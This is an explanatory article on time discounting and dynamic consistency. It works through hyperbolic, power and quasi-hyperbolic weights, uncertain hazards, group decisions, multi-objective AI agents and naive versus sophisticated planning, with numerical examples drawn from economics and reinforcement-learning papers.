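| Weights | Effective horizon on day 10 | On day 100 | On day 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Power, β = 3 | 4 days | 41 days | 414 days |
| Power, β = 2 | 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| Power, β = 1.5 | 30 days | 300 days | 3,000 days |

The other half of the weight can lie far in the future. A general formula in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) implies that for β = 2, the agent must look about 9k days ahead to cover 90% of the remaining weight.

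The agent grows more patient over time, but it never changes its mind about a given choice. Suppose an agent with β = 2 can choose between 100 immediately and 150 five days later. It takes the 100 if the offer comes before day 23 and waits if it comes later or on that day. For an offer that will come on day 50, it already prefers on day 1 to wait, and it still does when day 50 arrives, because the ratio of the weights on days 50 and 55 never changes.

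Hutter favours power discounting because any fixed horizon is too short for some task. A horizon of five moves is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. With power discounting, an agent's designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance. Hutter adds that the proportional horizon resembles human planning, since people aged k years rarely plan for more than the next k years.

A growing horizon also encourages an agent to keep learning. When an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts, trying one that looks worse means giving up expected winnings now for information that helps only later. An exponential agent values that future benefit over a fixed horizon, so it eventually stops experimenting and may stay with the worse machine for ever. Lattimore and Hutter note that a more far-sighted discount curve can avoid this under certain conditions, so that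 the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

### An early simulation

Lamont and colleagues also tested power discounting in their simulation, which offered a small immediate reward of 4 and a large reward of 1,000 after six steps in a row without taking the small one. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792, while always pursuing the large one earned 33,000.

With β = 1.01, the agent took the small reward for about 100 steps. It then began to collect the large one, at first with pauses and later without. It finished with 15,412. The researchers detected no inconsistent actions and attributed the change to the growing horizon.

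The weights alone can't explain why the agent is short-sighted early on. At step 1, a reward of 1,000 at step 6 is worth 1,000 × 6^(−1.01), or about 164, while six small rewards are worth about 10 in total. An agent that calculated these values exactly would pursue the large reward from the start. By Hutter's formula, its effective horizon is about 10^30 times its age, so it is far-sighted at every step.

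The hyperbolic runs have a similar problem. With κ = 1.8, Lamont and colleagues found that the agent took the small reward at every step while planning to set off for the large one at the next. With exact weights, the large reward is worth 100 if the agent sets off immediately, and six small rewards are worth about 8. The likely cause is the planning algorithm, which estimates values by sampling possible futures. Lamont and colleagues suspect that its errors caused the agent's erratic behavior in an exponential run. Their simulation therefore adds little support for the theory beyond the proofs.

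### Relative and absolute time

The date-based and delay-based agents have the same curve on day 0, but only the date-based agent is consistent. Rasmusen concludes that consistency depends on whether a person counts time from the present or from a fixed date, and that the shape of the curve is a separate question. To show this, he calculates the yearly discount rates that reproduce a hyperbolic curve with κ = 0.1 per year. The last column of the table below adds the rates that a delay-based agent with the same curve would use in year 3.

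| Year | Weight, deciding in year 0 | Discount rate for that year, deciding in year 0 | Date-based rate, deciding in year 3 | Delay-based rate, deciding in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 10% | – | – |
| 2 | 0.83 | 9% | – | – |
| 3 | 0.77 | 8% | – | – |
| 4 | 0.71 | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| 6 | 0.63 | 7% | 7% | 8% |

Rasmusen also matches the curve with quasi-hyperbolic weights. He sets β to 0.95 and lets δ vary from year to year, starting at 0.96, dropping to 0.92, and then rising to 0.94. Three different formulas can therefore produce the same seven numbers, so a reader can't tell from the numbers whether the person will stick to a plan.

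An inconsistent person may even prefer later rewards to sooner ones. Rasmusen imagines someone who always cares little about the present year and a lot about later ones, perhaps because they enjoy looking forward to things. In 2010 this person plans to consume a lot in 2015, but in 2015 they put it off again.

In Rasmusen's terminology, the agent with weights 1/(1 + κt) is an exponential discounter, while Drouhin (2009), in *Hyperbolic discounting may be time consistent*, calls such agents hyperbolic. Rasmusen can therefore say that hyperbolic discounting is always inconsistent and Drouhin that it need not be, although they agree about which agents keep their plans.

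One of Drouhin's examples is the weight k/t, which also follows from Lemoine's model. At age 20, a person with these weights values a reward at 40 at half its worth and a reward at 60 at a third. At age 30, the weights are three-quarters and a half. At both ages, the later reward counts for two-thirds as much as the earlier one. Drouhin points out that Ainslie used a hyperbolic curve in 1975 as evidence of inconsistency, although this version of the curve is consistent.

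### Hyperbolic discounting over a lifetime

With consistent hyperbolic weights, researchers can study the effects of the curve's shape separately from those of broken plans. Strulik and Trimborn do this in *Hyperbolic Discounting Can Be Good For Your Health* (2018), using a model of an American man who was 20 in 2000. He divides his income between consumption, savings and health care. His health deficits accumulate at an increasing rate, which health care slows, and he dies when they reach a limit.

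His weights are (1 + κk)/(1 + κt), where κ = 0.143 and k and t are in years since his 20th birthday. His discount rate for a given year is κ/(1 + κt), which falls from 14% at age 20 to 6% at about 30 and 2% in old age. Strulik and Trimborn compare him with a man who discounts at a constant 6%. They chose κ so that a steady income over the expected lifetime has about the same present value for both men and neither is more impatient overall.

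The hyperbolic discounter lives to 75.5, about four years longer than the man with a constant discount rate. He spends heavily when young but gives more weight to old age and saves for it. He spends 13% of his lifetime income on health care, compared with 3% for the man with a constant rate. When Strulik and Trimborn add smoking to the model, the gap in lifespan grows to almost 14 years, because the man with a constant rate spends about four times as large a share of his income on cigarettes.

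They fitted the model so that the hyperbolic discounter's life expectancy matched the actual figure, so the only prediction is the gap between his life expectancy and that of a man with a constant discount rate. The gap also depends on how they equalised the two men's impatience. In the version without smoking, a man with a constant rate of about 2.9% would live just as long as the hyperbolic discounter.

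The benefit disappears if the man restarts his curve. In *Time-inconsistent health behavior and its impact on aging and longevity*, Strulik and Werner use delay-based hyperbolic weights in a similar model. Their smokers plan to smoke less and spend more on health, but they keep revising those plans and die earlier than they had planned.

Consistent hyperbolic weights also imply that people become more patient with age. In Strulik and Trimborn's model, the delay that halves a reward's value is 7 years at age 20, 27 years at 40 and 47 years at 60. The evidence they cite on age is mixed. Older people were more patient in several studies, but patience declined between 70 and 85 in one study and was greatest in middle age in another. Even a steady rise in patience would not be enough to show consistency, because κ has to fall at exactly the pace that consistency requires.

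### The choice of origin

Tying the curve to a fixed date means giving up time invariance. An agent with κ = 0.2 that is offered 100 immediately or 150 in five days takes the 100 if the offer comes on day 0, but waits for the 150 if the same offer comes on day 10.

The United Kingdom's government could make its discount rates for public projects consistent by attaching them to calendar years, with 3.5% until 2056 and 3% from then until 2101. But in 2060 it would have to assess even a five-year project at 3%. It might approve a project with the same costs and benefits as one it had rejected in 2026, only because the year was different.

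The agent or its designer also has to choose the origin, the date from which t is counted. Exponential weights don't need one, because moving the origin back 20 days multiplies every weight by the same factor, γ^20, and so changes no choices. But with hyperbolic weights, the origin can matter a great deal. If Strulik and Trimborn had kept κ at 0.143 but counted t from birth, their 20-year-old would discount at 3.7% a year instead of 14.3%.

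Changing κ can have the same effect as changing the origin. As noted above, a κ of 0.2 is equivalent to weights of 1/t on a clock with a five-day head start. In general, the head start is 1/κ days, so choosing κ on day 0 amounts to choosing what age to assign the agent.

Two agents with the same κ but different origins can disagree about the same rewards on the same day. Suppose both have κ = 0.2, but the first counts from day 0 and the second from 20 days earlier. The first agent's weights on days 10 and 15 are 1/3 and 1/4, and the second agent's are 1/7 and 1/8. The first therefore needs about 133 on day 15 to give up 100 on day 10, while the second needs about 114. If the later reward is 120, the first takes the 100 and the second waits. Both agents are dynamically consistent, so consistency is no reason to prefer one origin to the other.

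A consistent agent must also keep the same origin. Suppose the agent in the running example loses track of the date on day 7 and starts counting again from 0. The rewards are now three and eight days away, so it values the 100 at 62.5 and the 150 at 57.7, and abandons its plan to wait. If it had restarted on day 3 instead, the values would have been 41.7 and 44.1, and it would still have waited for the 150. If it restarts at every decision, its weights become 1/(1 + κ(t − k)), and on day 10 it takes the 100.

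## Uncertain survival and groups with different discount rates

To use hyperbolic weights consistently, an agent must lower its rate parameter from κ on day 0 to κ/(1 + κk) on day k. An agent that learns about an unknown risk makes this change automatically. Its hyperbolic curve is an average of exponential curves, and each day of survival shifts the average towards the flatter ones. A group's curve is also an average of exponential curves when its members discount at different rates. Whether the group sticks to its plans depends on how it updates the average.

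### An unknown risk of losing the reward

Suppose an agent doesn't mind waiting but might lose a reward before it arrives, because the agent dies or someone breaks a promise. The hazard rate λ is the risk of loss per day, given that no loss has happened yet. If λ is constant and known, the chance that the reward has not been lost after t days is e^(−λt), so the agent discounts exponentially. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* compares this agent to a lender who sets the interest rate according to the borrower's risk of default.

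If the agent doesn't know λ, it should average e^(−λt) over all possible hazard rates, weighting each by its probability. Suppose its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, which has density (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ). The chance of surviving to day t is then

∫ (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/κ)/(1/κ + t) = 1/(1 + κt),

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. Peter Sozou explained hyperbolic discounting in this way in 1998. The curve flattens at long delays because a reward with a high hazard rate has almost no chance of lasting that long. Nearly all the remaining weight comes from the possibility that the hazard rate is low.

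A Bayesian agent revises its beliefs as the days pass. After surviving to day k, it multiplies the probability of each λ by e^(−λk), the chance of surviving that long at that rate, and rescales the results. The new density is proportional to e^(−λ(1/κ + k)). This is again an exponential distribution, with mean

1/(1/κ + k) = κ/(1 + κk).

With κ = 0.2, surviving ten days lowers the expected hazard from 0.2 to 0.067 per day.

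In the running example, suppose a single accident would destroy both rewards. On day 0 the agent values the 100 at 33.3 and the 150 at 37.5, so it plans to wait for the 150. If no accident has happened by day 10, the 100 is certain and the 150 has a 75% chance of surviving five more days. The 150 is therefore worth 112.5, and the agent still waits.

An agent that returns to its original beliefs at each decision doesn't keep this plan. On day 10 it still expects a hazard of 0.2, so it estimates only a 50% chance of getting the 150 and takes the 100. It is inconsistent because it ignores ten days of evidence.

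Survival gives the Bayesian agent no reason to change its plan. The plan for day 10 applied only if no accident happened before then, and the agent took this into account on day 0.

Halevy (2005) proves in *Diminishing Impatience* that the same is true for any pattern of risk. Let S(t) be the chance, judged on day 0, of surviving to day t. For an agent that has survived to day k, the chance of surviving to day t is S(t)/S(k). This is a factor for the decision date times a factor for the reward date, so it meets the condition for consistency whatever the shape of S. If the agent also discounts by delay for some other reason, that discounting must be exponential for the agent to stay consistent. Omar Azfar discussed the case of an unknown constant hazard combined with exponential discounting in 1999.

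### Static reversals without broken plans

Risk can therefore make a Bayesian agent's answers on a single day look hyperbolic, but it can't make the agent break its plans. Halevy illustrates this with promises that are either completely reliable or worthless. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a promise is worthless, and doesn't otherwise discount. They prefer 100 now to 110 in a year, because the 110 is worth only 88 to them. But they prefer 110 in eleven years to 100 in ten, because the same doubt reduces the two amounts to 88 and 80. If the 100 is available after ten years, they know the promise was reliable, so they still wait for the 110.

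If a stranger then offers them 100 now or 110 in a year, they have the same 20% doubt about the new promise and take the 100. They haven't broken a plan, because this is a different offer. But an observer who saw only their choices between immediate and delayed rewards might think they apply the same hyperbolic curve, starting from the present, at every decision.

Some evidence suggests that trust matters. Halevy cites a 1956 study by Alvin Mahrer in which children chose delayed rewards more often after the experimenters had strengthened their trust in the person making the promise. But this explanation predicts that people will be consistent without being stationary or time invariant, and few students in the choice-list experiment at the University of British Columbia had this combination.

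The risk of death is a less likely explanation for falling discount rates than the risk of a broken promise. Risk makes discount rates fall with delay only if the hazard falls too, but the risk of dying rises with age from about 14. Halevy replies that people don't know how frail they are. Those who survive learn that they are probably robust, and this can outweigh the effect of ageing.

In his model, a person's hazard is their unknown frailty multiplied by e^(bt), where b is the rate at which ageing raises the risk. If beliefs about frailty follow an exponential distribution, the expected hazard falls over time only if it starts above b. An adult's risk of death doubles roughly every eight years, so b is about 0.09 per year. For a young adult's expected hazard to fall, it would have to start above 9% a year, many times the true risk. The threshold is lower if beliefs about frailty are more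 spread out.

### Other averages of exponentials

The exponential distribution belongs to the gamma family, which has a shape parameter n as well as a mean. If beliefs about the hazard follow a gamma distribution with mean κ, the chance of surviving to day t is

1/(1 + κt/n)^n.

This is the generalised hyperbola, and n = 1 gives the ordinary one. A larger n means the agent is more certain about the hazard, and it brings the curve closer to the exponential e^(−κt). With κ = 0.2, the weight on day 10 is 0.333 for n = 1, 0.198 for n = 4, and 0.135 if the agent knows the hazard exactly.

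An agent that starts out more certain of the hazard revises its estimate less after surviving. After ten days, the expected hazard falls from 0.2 to 0.067 if n = 1, but only to 0.133 if n = 4. *Irreversible investment under weighted discounting* (Wei and Wei, 2024) gives a more general formula in which the rate has a known minimum. This minimum multiplies the whole discount curve by an exponential.

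Many other discount curves are averages of exponentials. *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules* (Tan, Wei and Zhou, 2019) identifies them using a theorem that Sergei Bernstein proved in 1928. A continuous discount curve is an average of exponentials exactly when its successive derivatives alternate in sign. The curve must fall, its fall must slow, the slowing must weaken, and so on through every derivative. A moving horizon fails this test because its weights stay level and then drop to zero.

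When time is counted in whole days, quasi-hyperbolic weights are also an average. With β = 0.6, they combine 60% of the exponential curve δ^t with 40% of a curve that gives weight only to the present. According to *Weighted discounting* (Ebert, Wei and Zhou), such averages can describe group discounting, uncertainty about the right discount rate, and present bias, separately or together. We can't tell from the shape of the curve which of these produced it.

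### A group of two

Suppose two people decide together on improvements to a house they share. They get the same utility from each improvement, but one has a daily discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5. They have equal say, so the group's weight on a reward t days away is the average of 0.9^t and 0.5^t.

On day 0, the group chooses between 1 unit on day 1 and 1.4 units on day 2. The average weights are 0.7 for day 1 and 0.53 for day 2, so the options are worth 0.7 and 0.742, and the group plans to wait. On day 1, it chooses again, still weighting its members equally. The smaller reward is now worth 1 and the larger one 1.4 × 0.7, or 0.98, so the group takes the smaller reward.

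The patient member always wants to wait and the impatient member never does, but the strength of their preferences changes, as the table shows.

| Decision date | Patient member's gain from waiting | Impatient member's loss from waiting | Group's choice with equal say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.234 | 0.15 | Wait |
| Day 1 | 0.26 | 0.3 | Don't wait |

On day 0, the impatient member cares little about either reward because both are in the future. When the smaller reward becomes available, the rewards' value to the impatient member has doubled, while their value to the patient member has grown by only a ninth.

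The group can keep its plan by multiplying each member's influence by their own discount factor every day. After one day, the ratio of their influence is 0.9 to 0.5, which gives the patient member a share of 0.643 and the impatient member 0.357. The group's weight on the next day is then 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757. At that weight, the larger reward is worth 1.06, so the group waits.

This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent thinks that its daily chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. After it survives one day, the probabilities of these two values become 0.643 and 0.357. Giving the group's members equal weight again corresponds to returning to the agent's original beliefs about its chance of survival.

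However, someone who is unsure which discount rate is right can't learn the answer by surviving. In 2001, the economist Martin Weitzman analysed a discount rate that is constant but unknown. As Halevy reports, Azfar noted that this leads to inconsistent choices. If an official gives equal probability to discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, waiting a day provides no new evidence, so the official still gives them equal probability on day 1 and reverses the choice just as the group does.

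Wei and Wei describe Sozou's result as one about people who are uncertain what discount rates to use. The formula for the curve is the same, but Sozou's uncertainty is about a hazard, and survival provides evidence about a hazard but not about what discount rates to use.

### Must groups be inconsistent?

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that the two-person example is typical. If members share the same utility function but have different discount factors, a group that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities is always biased towards the present. At long delays, the group's discount factor approaches that of its most patient member, because the other members' weights shrink faster. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's weight on utility at delay t is exactly 1/(1 + t). This is the same calculation as Sozou's,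 because an even spread of discount factors is equivalent to an exponential distribution of discount rates with mean 1.

The group might try to avoid the bias by adopting a single compromise factor, such as 0.7. But it would then sometimes reject a change that both members want. Suppose a change to the group's plans would add 0.48 units today, take away 1.4 tomorrow and add 1 the day after. The value of this change to someone with discount factor γ is

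0.48 − 1.4γ + γ².

At γ = 0.9 and at γ = 0.5, this is 0.03, so both members are in favour. At γ = 0.7, it is −0.01, so the group refuses.

Jackson and Yariv use examples of this kind to prove a general theorem about groups whose members all have different discount factors. If the group's collective utility function is consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition, and ranks one stream above another whenever every member does, then the group must follow the preferences of a single member. A group without such a dictator must therefore be inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences.

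Majority voting doesn't help either, because it can leave the group with no best option even on a single day. Suppose three voters with discount factors of 0, ½ and 1 compare a steady stream with two changes to it. Change A adds 1 unit today, removes 6 tomorrow and adds 6 the day after. Change B adds 2, removes 6 and adds 3 on the same days. The first and third voters prefer A to the steady stream, the first and second prefer B to A, and the second and third prefer the steady stream to B, so each option loses to another by two votes to one.

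Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, accept the theorem's mathematics but dispute its conclusion about inconsistency. Jackson and Yariv use "consistency" to mean stationarity, which must be combined with time invariance to ensure that a group keeps its plans. Jackson and Yariv acknowledge in a footnote that their definition is similar to the one based on keeping plans when streams are "evaluated in the same way in each period".

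Since a mixed group can't be stationary, it must give up either consistency or time invariance. Millner and Heal prove that a group maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities keeps its plans if and only if each member's influence on day k is proportional to

(influence on day 0) × (discount factor)^k.

This rule gave 0.643 and 0.357 in the example. It makes the group's weights depend on the date, counted from day 0. If influence stays constant instead, the group is time invariant but breaks some of its plans.

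Millner and Heal defend changing influence with an example of twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides it equally between them. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A time-invariant planner would ignore how this happened and divide the remaining money equally again, taking from Bertha to give to Ada. A consistent planner would let each twin keep what she has, which Millner and Heal think most people would find fairer.

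The declining influence of impatient members can also look fairer if we count past utility. Suppose the planner measures each twin's welfare by her total utility from the inheritance onward, discounted to that date, and always gives the two totals equal weight. Millner and Heal show that this planner makes the same choices as one who counts only future utility but lets Ada's influence shrink. We can't infer from the twins' choices which measure of welfare is right, because past utility doesn't affect what they choose.

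The story is less persuasive for the group of two. The twins divide their money and each spend their share as they like, but the group has to choose one stream for both members. Under the consistent rule, the impatient member's influence falls to about 5% after five days and 0.3% after ten. On day 10, this person cares about that day's reward as much as the patient member does, but has almost no say in it. The impatient member had more influence over the first few days, but may still want to reopen the agreement.

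Millner and Heal think that time invariance may better describe decisions by successive groups of people. Their example is a country that discovers an oil deposit large enough to last for generations. In each period, the citizens then alive decide how much to extract. The fact that earlier generations also included impatient people gives them no reason to reduce the influence of impatient citizens now. Millner and Heal predict that the country will keep revising its plans if each generation has the same mix of views, but they do not recommend this.

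### Evidence from groups

Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which people chose on behalf of others with different discount factors. About three-quarters of the choosers showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent by the paper's definition. But nobody had to wait, because blue, red and grey tokens stood for three successive dates. Each recipient's discount factor set the exchange rate between tokens and money. A recipient with a factor of 0.9, for example, got 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one.

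This design let the researchers control the recipients' discount factors exactly, but it didn't let them test whether the choosers would abandon a plan. Millner and Heal point out that the choosers never had the chance to reconsider after receiving the first reward, so the results are evidence only against stationarity.

Data on household spending offer some support for changing influence. In 2014, Abi Adams and colleagues rejected a model in which households are both consistent and time invariant. They found considerable support for a model in which household members have different discount factors and their influence changes in the way Millner and Heal describe. Adams and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that differences between partners make households inconsistent, but on Millner and Heal's reading, the households were keeping their plans.

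### Artificial agents with several objectives

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) studies the same problem for artificial agents. The objectives can belong to several people or to one person. In Pitis's main example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals.

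| Plan | Value on day 0 |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays on day 0 and plans to work from day 1. But on day 1, it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem has no solution if the agent's combined reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, is dynamically consistent, gives every objective some influence, and is indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good by every objective. The combined discount factor would then have to equal that of each objective, which is impossible if the objectives have different discount factors.

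The agent can solve the problem by remembering how much weight each objective has left. As in Millner and Heal's rule, it multiplies each weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. In the example, play has a weight of 0.5 on day 1 and work has 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work as planned. It needs to store only one extra number for each objective, not its whole history.

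An agent that serves several people therefore needs to know more than their preferences and the current state of the world. Pitis mentions a household robot that works for Alice and her husband Bob. If the robot gives them equal weight at every decision, it may abandon plans it made for them earlier. If it carries the weights forward, it keeps its plans, but the more patient person gradually gains control.

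Pitis doesn't think an agent should always be fully consistent. A fully consistent agent keeps acting on the preferences it had on the first day, although people's preferences change and later generations will have their own. As a compromise, Pitis proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent mixes the carried-forward weights with fresh ones at each step. A parameter η sets the share of carried-forward weights in the mix, so the agent is fully consistent when η = 1 and uses only fresh weights when η = 0.

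Pitis tests this in a version of the example where the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. With η = 0, the agent plays for five days and then every tenth day, and the plan is worth 2.635 by the day-0 weights. With η = 0.95, it plays for one day, works for 23 and then plays every tenth day, for a value of 3.163. With η = 1, it gets the full 3.200 but works forever after the first day, even though its preferences have changed.

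### Hyperbolic choices from noisy forecasts

An agent may also seem to discount hyperbolically because it can't judge distant rewards accurately. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models an agent that values all dates equally but doesn't know how good a future reward will be. The agent imagines the reward and gets an estimate that is right on average but has random error, with variance that grows in proportion to the delay.

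A Bayesian agent doesn't take such an estimate at face value. It combines the estimate with its prior belief about rewards of that kind, and relies more on the prior when the estimate is noisier. If the prior has mean μ, the agent's average forecast of a reward truly worth u, t days ahead, is

μ + (u − μ)/(1 + αt),

where α is the variance of the error for a one-day delay divided by the variance of the prior. If μ = 0, the average forecast is u/(1 + αt), as if the agent discounted hyperbolically.

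If α = 0.2 and μ = 0 in the running example, and the agent has to imagine how good the two rewards will be, its average forecasts on day 0 are 33.3 for the sooner reward and 37.5 for the later one. On day 10, it knows that the sooner reward is worth 100, but its average forecast for the later one is 75. The delay-based hyperbolic agent assigns the same values.

Individual agents vary because their errors differ. If the prior has a standard deviation of 100, about 47% of agents would choose the smaller reward on day 0 and about 69% would choose it on day 10. (Gabaix and Laibson write that all agents eventually choose the sooner reward in such cases, but their formula implies only that most do.)

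An outsider who knows the true values can therefore predict that many agents will switch to the smaller reward. The agents can't predict this themselves, because a Bayesian agent's best guess of its future forecast is always its present forecast. It would already have allowed for any change it could foresee. An agent that chooses the 150 on day 0 therefore intends to wait for it unless it learns something that makes the 100 look better.

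These reversals don't violate dynamic consistency, because the agent gets new information between the two decisions. They also depend on the prior. If μ is above 50 in the example, the average forecast for the later reward on day 10 is more than 100, and most agents wait. Gabaix and Laibson argue that μ is often close to zero, partly because good and bad events are both common, and partly because even a pleasant activity takes time the agent could have spent on something else.

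Some evidence suggests that poor forecasting can look like impatience. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden in which monkeys seemed to discount by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but showed very little discounting when the task resembled foraging. In another experiment, people who had an extra hour to think before dividing up work made more patient choices.

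The model also predicts that agents will never pay to restrict their later choices. This prediction fits the rarity of products people buy only to bind themselves, but it doesn't explain the link between commitment and broken plans in the Berkeley experiment on tedious work.

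## What an agent with inconsistent weights does

Discount weights determine which plan an agent prefers on each day. If those preferences conflict, the agent's behaviour also depends on what it expects to do later and on whether it can restrict its later choices.

On day 0, the hyperbolic agent in the running example prefers the 150, but on day 10 it prefers the 100. Suppose it can also have 35 units on day 0 if it gives up both later rewards. By its day-0 weights, the 150 is worth 37.5, the immediate reward 35 and the 100 33.3. If the agent expects to wait for the 150, it turns down the 35 but then takes the 100 on day 10. If it foresees this change of mind, it takes the 35. If it can bind itself to wait, it turns down the 35 and gets the 150.

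### Naive, committed and sophisticated agents

A naive agent chooses the best plan by its present weights and expects to follow it, but chooses again whenever it can. A committed agent chooses the same plan but makes later changes impossible or penalizes them. A sophisticated agent can't bind itself, but it correctly predicts its later choices and picks the best action given those choices.

Strotz presented commitment and sophisticated planning as two strategies for people who have learned to distrust their future behaviour. He called people who never learn to plan consistently "spendthrifts". In 1968, Pollak worked out how naive and sophisticated consumers would spend, and corrected part of Strotz's analysis.

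Foresight helps only if the agent can act on it in advance. Without the offer of 35, the sophisticated agent takes the 100 on day 10, like the naive agent. On day 0, the sophisticated agent values waiting at 37.5 and taking the 100 at 33.3, so it would pay up to the difference, 4.2 units, to rule out taking the 100. The naive agent would pay nothing, because it expects to wait anyway.

Strotz had his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. His other examples of commitment include Christmas savings clubs and joining the army. He thought people would commit themselves more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. Commitment can also favour the present, as when someone buys on credit, enjoying the purchase now and binding their later self to pay.

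### Endless delay

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which naive planning leads to the worst possible result. At each step, the agent can either stop and collect a one-time reward or continue and get nothing for that step. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on.

Suppose a naive agent has a moving horizon of two steps, so it ignores everything after the next step. At step 1 it can take a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so it continues, planning to stop at step 2. At step 2 it can take 2/3 now or 3/4 at step 3, so it continues again. The next reward is always larger, so the agent never stops and never gets a reward.

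An exponential agent with γ = 0.95 continues only if waiting one more step raises the reward by more than about 5.3%. The increase is 33% at step 1, 12.5% at step 2, 6.7% at step 3 and 4.2% at step 4. The agent therefore plans from the start to stop at step 4, and it does, collecting a reward of 4/5.

Game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because few strategic games have rewards like these.

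Hyperbolic weights can also make an agent delay endlessly. Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, describe a smoker who gives suffering s years away a weight of 1/(1 + s). The suffering that quitting causes grows by about 65% a year, in proportion to e^(s/2). A smoker who never quits avoids suffering until death, but then suffers as much as if they had quit on that date.

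The discounted cost of quitting in s years is proportional to e^(s/2)/(1 + s), which is lowest at s = 1. The naive smoker therefore always plans to quit in a year. In the last year of life, waiting until death has the lowest discounted cost, so the smoker never quits. If the smoker had ten years to live at the start, the cost at death is e^5, or about 148, times the cost of quitting immediately.

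A sophisticated smoker can work backwards from death. Never quitting seems better than quitting at once only in about the last 2.5 years of life, while e^(s/2) is less than 1 + s, so anyone still smoking 2.5 years before death would quit then. Waiting for that date is likewise worthwhile only if it is less than 2.5 years away, so anyone still smoking five years before death would quit then. Repeating the argument gives another quitting date 7.5 years before death. A smoker with ten years to live therefore quits after about 2.5 years, when the burden of quitting is 3.4 times what it was at the start.

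### Backward induction on three dates

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate sophisticated planning with a smaller problem. On date 1, the agent gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to rewards on dates 1, 2 and 3. On date 2, it gives weights of 3 and 1 to rewards on dates 2 and 3. It can stop on date 1 with a reward of 4, or take a reward of 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take either a reward of 3 on date 2, or a reward of 1 on date 2 and another of 3 on date 3. It makes this choice on date 2.

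| Plan | Rewards on dates 1, 2 and 3 | Value on date 1 | Value on date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on date 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Continue, then take the 3 on date 2 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait for date 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The naive agent continues because it expects to wait until date 3. On date 2 it takes the reward of 3 instead, so it ends up with rewards worth only 5 by its date-1 weights.

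The sophisticated agent sees that on date 2 it would take the 3, so continuing is really worth 5. Stopping is worth 8, so it stops. In this method, called backward induction, the agent solves the last decision first and then treats the answer as fixed when solving the decision before it.

If the agent could bind itself on date 1, it would continue and wait for date 3, for a value of 9. This is 1 more than the value of 8 it gets without binding. Because date-1 rewards have a weight of 2, the agent would give up at most half a unit of its date-1 reward to bind itself.

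Now suppose the tempting reward on date 2 is 1 instead of 3. The agent would then wait on date 2, so on date 1 it continues and gets 9. The agent is better off because an option it didn't want to take has become worse.

Lattimore and Hutter use a pair of problems like these to prove that maximising a discounted sum can't always reproduce sophisticated behaviour. A coin toss decides which problem the agent faces. In one, it chooses rewards of 4, 0, 0 although 1, 1, 3 is available, and in the other it does the opposite. No single set of weights can strictly favour both choices.

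### Subgame-perfect policies

Backward induction needs a last date. For problems without one, Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent as a series of players, one for each date, who each choose that date's action. A policy is subgame-perfect if, after every possible history, the player whose turn it is can't do better by changing only their own action while all later players follow the policy.

They prove that at least one such policy exists, whatever the weights, if three conditions hold. The agent must have finitely many possible actions and observations, its rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the discounted value of all rewards after day N must shrink to zero as N grows, however the agent acts.

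The proof replaces the endless problem with longer and longer finite ones, in which all rewards after some day are zero. Backward induction solves each one. Because there are only finitely many ways to act up to any given day, infinitely many of the solutions agree up to day 1, infinitely many of those agree up to day 2, and so on. The actions they agree on form a policy for the endless problem. This policy is subgame-perfect because any profitable change of action would also have been profitable in a long enough finite problem.

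There may be more than one subgame-perfect policy. In the endless-delay example, an agent with a two-step horizon should stop if its next self will continue, since it would otherwise get nothing within its horizon. It should continue if its next self will stop, since the next reward is larger. One subgame-perfect policy therefore stops at every odd step, and the only other one stops at every even step. The agent gets 1/2 at step 1 under the first policy and 2/3 at step 2 under the second.

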